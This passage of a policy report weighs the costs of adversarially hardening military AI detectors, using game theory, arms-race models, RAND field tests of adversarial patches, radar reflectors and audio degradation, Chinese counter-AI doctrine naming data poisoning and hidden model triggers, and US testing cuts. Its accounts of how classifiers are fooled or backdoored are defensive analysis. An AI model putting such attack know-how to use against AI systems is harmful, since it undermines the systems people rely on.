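Suppose the enemy attacks to hide vehicles, so errors under attack are misses, and the extra errors on clean images are false alarms. If a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls from 7% to about 1.5%. If the enemy instead makes harmless objects look like targets, and the extra errors on clean images are missed vehicles, the same weighting raises the threshold to about 28%.

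A buyer therefore needs to know which errors hardening adds, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. If the added errors fall mainly on the rarer class, as in the models of Dobriban and colleagues, a detector looking for rare vehicles will miss more of them, which weakens the case for hardening.

### An opponent who chooses when to attack

The formula treats the attack rate as fixed, but the enemy chooses it and attacks more often when attacks work. In a simple game using the CIFAR-10 figures, an army chooses between standard and hardened detectors, and the enemy decides whether to disguise each vehicle. Disguise takes time and materials, so the enemy considers it worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an error by at least 50 percentage points. Disguise raises that chance by 99.5 points against a standard detector but by only about 18 against a hardened one.

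If all the detectors are standard, the enemy will disguise every vehicle, and the army will do better by hardening the detectors. Once they are all hardened, the enemy will stop disguising its vehicles, and the army will do better with standard detectors again, so neither side can settle on a single choice.

Game theorists solve such problems with a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other side no reason to change its behaviour. Here the army hardens about 61% of its detectors. A disguise then raises the chance of an error by 0.61 × 18 + 0.39 × 99.5, or about 50 points, so the enemy gains nothing by disguising more vehicles or fewer. The enemy disguises about 7% of its vehicles, the break-even attack rate, because standard and hardened detectors are equally accurate only at that rate.

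An army in this position would see few attacks, but if it went back to standard detectors, the enemy would start disguising every vehicle, and the detectors' accuracy would fall from about 92% to zero. A low attack rate can be a result of hardening, so it isn't good evidence that an army can do without it. If disguises became somewhat cheaper in this game, the army would harden more of its detectors, and the enemy would still disguise about 7% of its vehicles.

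The army can achieve higher accuracy if the enemy knows what share of its detectors are hardened. If the enemy believes that share is slightly more than 61%, it has no reason to disguise anything, and the army's overall accuracy rises to about 96%. An army might therefore want rivals to know that it hardens its detectors, while keeping secret which attacks it trains against.

The enemy may also be unable to attack most of the inputs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), a game-theoretic study, finds that if the attacker can influence only a small share of inputs, a rational defender may keep the standard model even though the attacker always attacks. It suggests that the share could realistically be as low as 1%. That may be true of a surveillance drone, since most of its images show empty ground and the enemy can disguise only its own vehicles. At a 1% attack rate, using the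 CIFAR-10 figures, hardening is worthwhile only if an error on an attacked image does about eight times as much harm as an error on a clean one. For an army hunting a few important vehicles, it could easily do that much harm.

### When the enemy's behaviour is what the model predicts

In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffman (2021) considers the same trade-off for defending computer networks. He begins with a hypothetical developer of self-driving cars, who can choose a system that crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions or one that crashes once in a hundred thousand miles but is harder to fool. Hoffman thinks the developer could reasonably choose the first system if few people have both the means and the motive to attack cars, and the second if the threat is much greater.

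The robust system adds nine crashes per million miles, so if every attack crashes the ordinary system and none crashes the robust one, the robust system is safer once there are more than nine attacks per million miles. That threshold is a tiny share of the car's camera images, far below the 7% break-even share for CIFAR-10, because the ordinary system almost never crashes without an attack. When errors without an attack are this rare, hardening can make them ten times as common and still improve safety at a very low attack rate.

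The car's developer is mainly trying to predict the road, and attackers are a separate problem. Hoffman argues that the choice is harder when the model is meant to predict what an adversary does. A program that looks for malicious network traffic faces both ordinary malware and malware altered to evade it. Training it on altered traffic might make it worse at spotting the unaltered kind, so the developer has to choose which kind to miss.

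A detector of enemy vehicles is in the same position, since both the painted and the unpainted trucks belong to the enemy. For the break-even rate, the relevant q is therefore the share of the enemy's *vehicles* that carry a disguise, which could be much higher than the share of all images that contain one. The enemy also benefits when hardening makes the detector less accurate on unpainted trucks. If it learns that an army has hardened its detectors, it can leave its trucks unpainted and get more of them past without any effort.

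Hoffman also warns that training a system on artificial attacks may make it more vulnerable to real ones if the two differ. A partial solution is a classifier that learns only the signs of a malicious file, so an attacker cannot disguise malware by adding harmless-looking content. It is less accurate overall, but the defender knows which trick it resists and can use other tools against other tricks. According to Hoffman, Microsoft's antivirus service runs three such classifiers alongside other defences.

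He considers computer networks an unusually difficult setting, even compared with autonomous weapons. Attackers can probe a network constantly and learn from one another's failures, whereas weapons are used against an enemy only occasionally and military capabilities change more slowly. If he is right, an army has more time to respond than an antivirus company. The contrast seems weaker now than it did in 2021, because Russia can repaint a truck about as easily as Ukraine can retrain a drone.

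### Whether these attacks work in the field

Hardening is less worthwhile if an enemy cannot carry out the attacks it prevents. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects endanger US military systems less than academic papers imply. They imagined one side searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, and examined how the enemy might fool each of these sources.

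Keeping the model secret gave little protection in tests on a simple CIFAR-10 classifier with 73% clean accuracy. An attacker with a full copy of the model reduced its accuracy to 8%, and an attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%.

The researchers put printed patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 120 metres. Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection almost to zero, but the printed ones stopped working above about 30 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that the enemy might need patches as large as football fields to avoid detection by an aircraft at a realistic distance.

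They add that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would leave the vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames per second. This is too reassuring, because it treats errors in different frames as independent. The Jeep test is also fairly weak evidence, because none of the three detectors had a class for Jeeps and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch. In the outdoor tests that Woo and Lee report, roof patches still worked from 40 and 60 metres.

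Adding simulated reflectors to vehicles lowered a radar detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues therefore emphasize speed. They compare AI with radar in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's equipment and the side that noticed and adapted faster gained an advantage. They expect a software fix to take days or weeks to develop and hours to distribute, while the time needed to notice the attack depends largely on luck and how often people check the system.

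Fast retraining sacrifices less accuracy than hardening in advance, because the army defends only against attacks that the enemy actually uses. It works badly against attacks that hide objects, since the army may not find out that it missed a vehicle. It also doesn't help with targets missed before the fix arrives.

### Cheaper ways to deceive

The enemy may not need adversarial examples at all. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues compared four ways of disguising a recorded voice from a program that identifies speakers:

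| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10% significantly lowered accuracy, and people could not hear the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had designed the adversarial noise to fool a different kind of program, one that transcribes speech. But the noise also did not survive radio transmission, and the crude methods require no knowledge of the model.

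Cheap deception reduces G in the break-even calculation. Training a classifier against small pixel changes won't help it find a truck under a net, and any good classifier should label a convincing inflatable tank as a tank. If hardening blocks one kind of attack and the enemy switches to decoys, the army still loses clean accuracy and gets little in return. The RAND study did not cover decoys or attacks through computer networks, so its low estimate of the risk does not apply to them.

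Combining several sensors gives broader protection, since a printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on radar. But Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues warn against relying on a simple majority vote among the sensors. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded its record of her movement each time.

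### Evidence that armed forces plan to attack AI

China's armed forces intend to attack enemy AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" aimed at an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. The doctrine includes coatings and emitters that make one vehicle resemble another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists adversarial attacks, corrupting training data and planting hidden triggers in models as available methods.

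In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, the defending side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The attackers, guided by their sensors and AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys and revealed their own positions. They had lost more than half their artillery units by the time the organisers stopped the exercise. According to Defense One, Chinese companies also sell camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

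Militaries are also using more AI that an opponent could attack. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, report that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems. They expect data corruption to become a military strategy. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, from the US military academy at West Point, distinguishes this kind of poisoning from adversarial inputs, which it compares to camouflage. Adversarial training defends against adversarial inputs but does little about poisoned training data.

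None of this establishes how often an opponent would attack, because what armies write and rehearse is better evidence of their intentions than of their attack rate. A former head of digital transformation at the CIA writes in The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* that hostile operations against AI often develop faster than US defences. But the most vivid Chinese example used decoys, against which hardening would probably have helped little. A major opponent therefore seems likely to attack military AI often, but it seems much less likely that most of its attacks would be the kind that developers usually train against.

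Exercises could reduce the uncertainty. Defense One recommends giving units that play the enemy in US exercises their own AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment, and including real and fake targets in every major exercise. The army could then run standard and hardened detectors on the same footage and measure the accuracy that hardening loses and gains when the tricks are realistic. It would learn less about the attack rate, because a unit playing the enemy follows instructions on how often to attack.

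## What models of arms races predict if robustness is costly

Even above the break-even attack rate, a state in an arms race may skip hardening to field a system before its rival does. Economists and AI researchers have modeled such races mathematically, mostly as competitions between companies or countries to develop very powerful AI. In most of these models, safety only slows a competitor down or weakens its product, so their predictions apply to robustness only to the extent that it has the same effects.

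### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

$$c - s$$

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

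A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the team considers them equally bad.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut reduces its expected payoff by ε. The gain, εes/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, when

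$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

Knowing everyone's capability can increase the danger. If the strongest team leads the next by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The second team then gets a payoff of about s − Δ instead of the (1 − e)s it would get by losing, so overtaking is better for it whenever Δ is less than es. The leader therefore cuts its safety to Δ/e, where the second team no longer gains by overtaking. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster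 with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1 is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing about capabilities.

These predictions all follow from a score in which safety never helps a team win. That assumption fits some military precautions reasonably well, such as long trials or human approval of every strike. But it fits poorly when the precaution is protecting a detector against an enemy who is trying to fool it, because nobody in this model attacks anyone's AI.

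### Laggards and risk compensation

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they learn how to make it safer. Early deployment may bring an advantage, but it creates shared risks such as accidental escalation of a crisis.

If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is not very capable, the weaker state leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker state is close behind, it gives up some safety for a chance at an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. Two armies at war with similar drones look more like the second case, so the one slightly behind would have the stronger reason to field something unsafe.

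In a related model by Trager, Bova and three colleagues, competitors choose between a stronger but riskier version of a system and a safer but weaker one. The research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of the model and uses it to explain why a safety breakthrough might leave the world no safer. The breakthrough lets competitors build systems as strong as before with less risk, but it also makes stronger systems that used to be too dangerous worth the risk to a competitor that wants to win.

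This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, it usually cancels only part of the benefit, but competition can make it cancel all of it. In rare cases the total risk rises, although Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. Safety improvements reduce risk most reliably when competitors are so reckless that they already build the strongest systems they can, because they then have no way to turn extra safety into extra performance.

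An army could offset the safety gained from hardening its detectors by relying on them more. Suppose hardening halves the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles by mistake. If commanders then let the detector order twice as many strikes without human approval, just as many civilians die.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large this effect might be among three AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. In the baseline case, they put half their computing power into making their AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and nothing else changed, that chance would fall to 63%. But the companies respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capability, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the safety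 gain. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, so these figures show only that faster racing can cancel a substantial part of a safety gain without cancelling all of it.

### When robustness helps a state to win

An enemy who attacks the AI changes the incentives. The following illustration and its numbers were invented for this report.

Let s now stand for robustness, from 0 for a standard detector to 1 for the most hardened one available. Clean accuracy is 95 − 20s² percent, so each further step of hardening costs more accuracy than the last, as it did with TRADES. Robust accuracy is 70s percent. Hardening also delays each new version of the detector, which makes it less useful by 7s points because the enemy's equipment has changed in the meantime. If the enemy attacks a share q of the inputs, the detector's overall performance is

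$$P(s) = (1-q)(95 - 20s^2) + 70qs - 7s$$

With an attack rate of 30%, this gives:

| Robustness s | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Performance P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0% | 66.5 |
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 17.5% | 69.1 |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 35.0% | 70.0 |
| 0.8 | 82.2% | 56.0% | 68.7 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 66.5 |

Performance rises with s up to s* = 0.5 and then falls. A state that cares only about its own fighting power will harden its detectors to s* even without a treaty.

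Suppose two rivals have agreed on a robustness of 0.8 because it would spare more civilians. Either can gain 1.3 points of performance by going back to 0.5. If both do, neither gains an advantage, and more civilians die. But neither has a reason to go below 0.5, since that would make its own weapons worse, so racing erodes only the robustness above s*.

The same change would set a minimum level of safety, s*, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If a team's score were c + P(s) instead of c − s, a team below s* could improve both its chance of winning and its chance of avoiding disaster by adding safety. Greater enmity or more rivals could reduce safety towards s* but not below it.

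In the illustration, the peak is at

$$s^* = \frac{70q - 7}{40(1-q)}$$

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. It rises with the attack rate, because robustness helps on attacked inputs and lowers accuracy on the rest:

| Attack rate | s* with the delay above | s* with twice the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.58 |

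Delay, by contrast, lowers s*. At an attack rate of 30%, s* would be 0.75 if hardening took no time, and zero if the delay did three times as much harm as in the first column. A war could raise or lower s*. The enemy attacks more often, which makes robustness more valuable, but equipment and tactics also change faster, which makes each week of delay more harmful.

However, P(s) is an average, and an army that is losing may not want to maximize it. Suppose that the 30% attack rate is a guess, and that the enemy is equally likely to attack no inputs or 60% of them. A standard detector's performance is then either 95 or 38, while the hardened detector at s* scores either 86.5 or 53.5. The hardened detector is better on average, but if the army needs a performance of at least 90 to avoid defeat, only the standard detector can reach it, with a probability of one half. An army that is well ahead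 and needs only 50 would choose the hardened detector, because it scores above 50 in both cases.

A desperate laggard might therefore go below s*, as the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* skimps on safety when its rival is hostile and close. A state that expects to win is more likely to stay at or above s*.

### A state's own losses and shared risk

P(s) includes only harm to the state that owns the detector, such as missed targets and late deliveries. It leaves out shared risks, such as a misidentified aircraft starting a wider war, which a selfish state has less reason to reduce.

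Gan separates this motive from the desire to win. Each of the three companies in the model counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and each also wants the prize for commercial leadership. Racing takes them through the dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months:

| Conditions | Chance of catastrophe |
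|---|---|
| Racing | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates, but still competes for the prize | 33% |
| No advantage from speed in winning the prize, but each company counts only a third of the danger | 12% |
| Common rule | 6% |

Removing either the competition for the prize or the neglect of other companies' losses greatly reduces the risk, because the two reinforce each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same gain. In this calibration, the competition does more harm, but making each company bear the full damage would still help a great deal.

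Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When there are more competitors, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

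This reasoning doesn't apply to a detector that misses painted trucks. The army that fielded the detector suffers most of the harm and can avoid it by hardening the detector, whatever its rival does. The gloomiest predictions therefore concern risks that rivals share, rather than ordinary battlefield robustness, which mostly affects the army that fields the system.

But racers are not always careful, even when they alone would bear the losses. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a player who ignores safety develops v times as fast but loses everything with probability p. In the main version, the setback harms nobody else. Players copy those who do well, and the prize for finishing first is large and can be won soon.

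If everyone is careful, two rivals finish together and split the prize. If everyone is careless, they also split it, v times as quickly, but each loses everything with probability p. Being careful is better for all of them when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

A careless player who meets a careful one, however, takes the whole prize unless there is a setback. This temptation means that careful behaviour spreads only when

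$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, players ignore safety even though they would all do better if nobody ignored it. The results were the same when the players shared the harm from a setback.

The prospect of its own losses therefore gives a state a reason to make its systems robust only if those losses would reduce its chance of winning by more than the time saved by skipping robustness would increase it. This is probably true of a detector that fails under attack during a battle, but it might not be true of a weakness that the enemy may discover next year, if the side that deploys first can win before then.

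### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race would last nine rounds.

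The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, and this risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two. The regressions suggest that its members chose Unsafe more often, as one would expect, although a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

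The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. It comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so falling behind raised them. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, leaders were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

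The evidence that people copy their rivals is stronger. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. An army might drop its testing after learning that an enemy had done so. But participants could see each other's choices after every round, which armies usually can't do.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it does not show how people would behave without one. The setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not test shared risk. Unsafe was always faster, so nobody could win by being safer. The experiment therefore tests robustness only above s*, where safety and performance conflict.

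Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to the risk, the rival's choices and their position in the race. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the score, and changing the required answer format could change its later choices. Simulated races like these are poor evidence of what governments would do.

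### When rivals can slow down together

Selfish competitors may slow down without a treaty if the shared danger is large enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

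A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race:

| Hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race |
| Between the two limits | Race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keep pace with safety |

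If both firms speed up, each gains only α − β, because the rival's progress cancels part of the benefit, so even a modest hazard leaves both worse off. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gains the full α from its own progress, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is larger. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, racing leaves both firms worse off once the hazard exceeds 0.5, but a firm will slow down alone only once it exceeds 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to slow down together, yet they may race because each expects the other to.

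Faster progress in safety lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier. This result is more hopeful than risk compensation, in which competitors offset part of a safety gain by moving faster. The two results are compatible because Fudenberg and Koh study whether restraint can last, while Gan calculates how fast companies move when it doesn't.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. Between the two limits, restraint may then survive only if the rival can respond soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. The newer model seems more realistic for armies that keep updating their systems. Since armies usually hide what their AI can do until they use it, the model implies that they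 will find restraint difficult.

One competitor might try to start the process by slowing down first. According to the University of Chicago, a firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its rivals to slow down too. But in Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way when one company adopts the safer pace, and they may even speed up if the prize is small enough compared with the rest of what they stand to lose.

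The result for low hazards may be the most relevant to battlefield robustness. A detector that is easy to fool mostly harms its owner and the people nearby. The shared danger is probably too small to make rival armies slow down together, so each army would make its detectors robust only if that served its own interest.

### How much winning first is worth

The predictions depend heavily on the advantage of being first. When Gan halved the effect of an early arrival on a company's odds of winning the prize, the companies cut the share of computing power they used for capability from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 49%. Doubling the effect raised the share to 95%, the highest possible, and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. With two companies instead of three, the share was 11% and the chance of catastrophe was 53%.

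A better detector is not usually a prize of this kind, because the enemy can repaint its trucks or copy the software. A lead may last only weeks, and an army can spend a week hardening a model without losing the war. This should make the race less destructive than one to build the first superhuman AI. An offensive that depends on surprise is an exception, because a detector that arrives a week late may be useless.

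Who competes with whom also matters. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the race of Han and colleagues on different networks. When every player had the same number of rivals, restricting competition to neighbours made little difference. When a few players had many connections and most had few, unsafe development became less common in almost every setting. They suggest that a regulator could influence everyone by persuading a few well-connected competitors. Large arms suppliers that sell to many armies might play that role, but the result offers little help to two armies already fighting each other.

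For robustness, the value of s* probably matters more than any of these assumptions. In the illustration, the most hardened detector classifies 70% of attacked inputs correctly. If developers had trained it against the wrong attack and it classified less than about 23% of them correctly, s* would be zero even if the enemy attacked 30% of the time. Any hardening would then be a handicap, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a state that wanted only to win would do none.

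## Whether wartime pressure leads armed forces to cut robustness

Armed forces rarely disclose whether they harden their models, so the evidence on how they respond to pressure comes mostly from their orders, budgets and testing rules. Most of this evidence is American because the United States publishes more of these documents than its rivals do.

Under wartime pressure, an army may skip hardening or testing to save time. If it needs thousands of cheap drones, it may choose a small model over a more robust one that needs a heavier processor. It may also buy whichever model scores best on clean images, because it has no score for performance under attack. The evidence is strongest for cuts that save time.

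### The January 2026 AI strategy

The current strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the strategy as a memo on 9 January. He wants the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a main criterion for buying them. He also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a law.

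Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he thinks testing rules slow both, although removing obstacles to testing could also mean more testing.

He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend, which does not guarantee adversarial robustness. A detector can do what its developers intended on every ordinary image and still miss a painted truck. The quotation shows that Hegseth worries more about delay than about one kind of safety, but not that he has decided to give up adversarial robustness. The 30-day target is better evidence of what might happen to testing.

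The armed services usually need three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, the US Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. To meet the target, they would have to cut that time by at least two-thirds. Some of that time probably goes on paperwork, so a faster process would not necessarily weaken the tests.

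Updating models quickly can also improve robustness. Hegseth argues that commercial models are steadily becoming more robust, and he wants updates to arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt". The RAND researchers who tested patches on a Jeep also favoured fast adaptation. But a new model is not necessarily safer for every task. Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to planted text depended heavily on the task, so an army still has to test each model on the tasks the army will give it.

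Armed forces could often harden a model within 30 days, since many models need only hours or days of adversarial training on hardware that a rich state can afford. The developer of a commercial model does most of the hardening before the army receives it. Independent testing is harder to speed up because it needs people who understand both the military task and the attacks an enemy might try.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

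The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes a Pentagon directive that makes the office responsible for judging whether tests of autonomous weapons were realistic enough, "including potential adversary action". The office should therefore check whether a drone's detector has been tested against trucks painted to fool it.

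In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 civilian positions to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the original positions were filled and that the office had grown back to 45 positions by September. Fewer people therefore left than the number of positions cut. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those no longer overseen had finished testing, merged or ended.

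The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. For about two months they had trouble getting test data because work on a support contract had stopped. Staff worried that the armed services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid some tests. By February 2026 the staff were overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route.

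It is unclear how much the office's ability to test AI declined. The reorganisation eliminated the directorate for emerging technologies, and staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare. But the office also gained units for cyber and space, which hired faster than most other units. GAO identified a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented weaknesses, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

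Outsiders can now check less for themselves. In a letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website, members of the two armed services committees complain that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. They also say that Hegseth's plan cut the office's budget by almost 80%.

Hegseth ordered these cuts the year before the Iran campaign, so the campaign cannot have caused them. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he calls the functions he wants to remove redundant or not required by law, and says they hinder fielding the best systems quickly. He later defended his wider changes to weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

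That argument has some force, because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon as well as from using a bad one. It is much weaker for faults that show up only under attack. If nobody tests for them beforehand, the enemy may be the first to find them, and a risk accepted during procurement becomes a risk in military operations.

### AI in the Iran campaign

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how heavily US forces relied on AI against Iran. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

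Kane and Chaudhry support removing many old rules but argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it deploys. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies that could supply leading AI models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without expanding its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match. They also think that rushed evaluation could slow adoption, because operators will stop using a model if nobody has worked out when it fails. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so cutting requirements has not reliably produced faster results.

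In the campaign, US forces used AI at a pace that left little time to check each target. The campaign does not show whether they skipped hardening, whether Iran tried to fool the models, or whether hardening would have helped. If AI had contributed to every strike, one extra percentage point of wrong targets would have meant 130 more strikes on the wrong place, whether Iranian deception or a hardened model's lower clean accuracy caused the errors.

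### Small processors and clean scores

Dominika Kunertova argues that the falling cost of warfare will make it difficult to add shielding or hardening to weapons, because such protection affects cost, weight and endurance. Her report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026), also notes that military AI often has to run on small devices with strict limits on size, weight and power.

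This is only indirect evidence about adversarial training, because Kunertova is discussing protection in general, including physical protection of hardware. Adversarial training itself adds no weight to a drone, but it can do so indirectly if robustness requires a larger network and therefore a bigger processor or battery. The compressed radar models show that even this increase can be small on a narrow task, so an army that rejects a hardened model because of its size may not have tried to compress it.

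Armed forces can give up robustness without deciding to, by choosing the model with the highest accuracy on clean inputs. A standard model looks better than an adversarially trained one to a buyer who doesn't test them under attack.

US rules make this mistake possible. The January strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed, and it bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. It also calls for a benchmark of models' objectivity. None of these measures requires testing a system under attack. Enemy deception would affect missions during a war, but not in peacetime, when nobody is trying to fool American drones with painted trucks.

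The Pentagon's manual for testing AI has a similar gap, according to Courtney. It covers robustness to unfamiliar data but does not require testers to attack the model deliberately. A system could therefore pass the tests and still be "operationally competent yet adversarially fragile".

Combat footage may not correct the problem either. Kunertova writes that developers train vision models on thousands of drone videos of successful strikes. These videos will show few of the vehicles that drones failed to recognise. If developers also test their models on this footage, they will overestimate how well the models recognise vehicles disguised in the same way as the ones that were missed.

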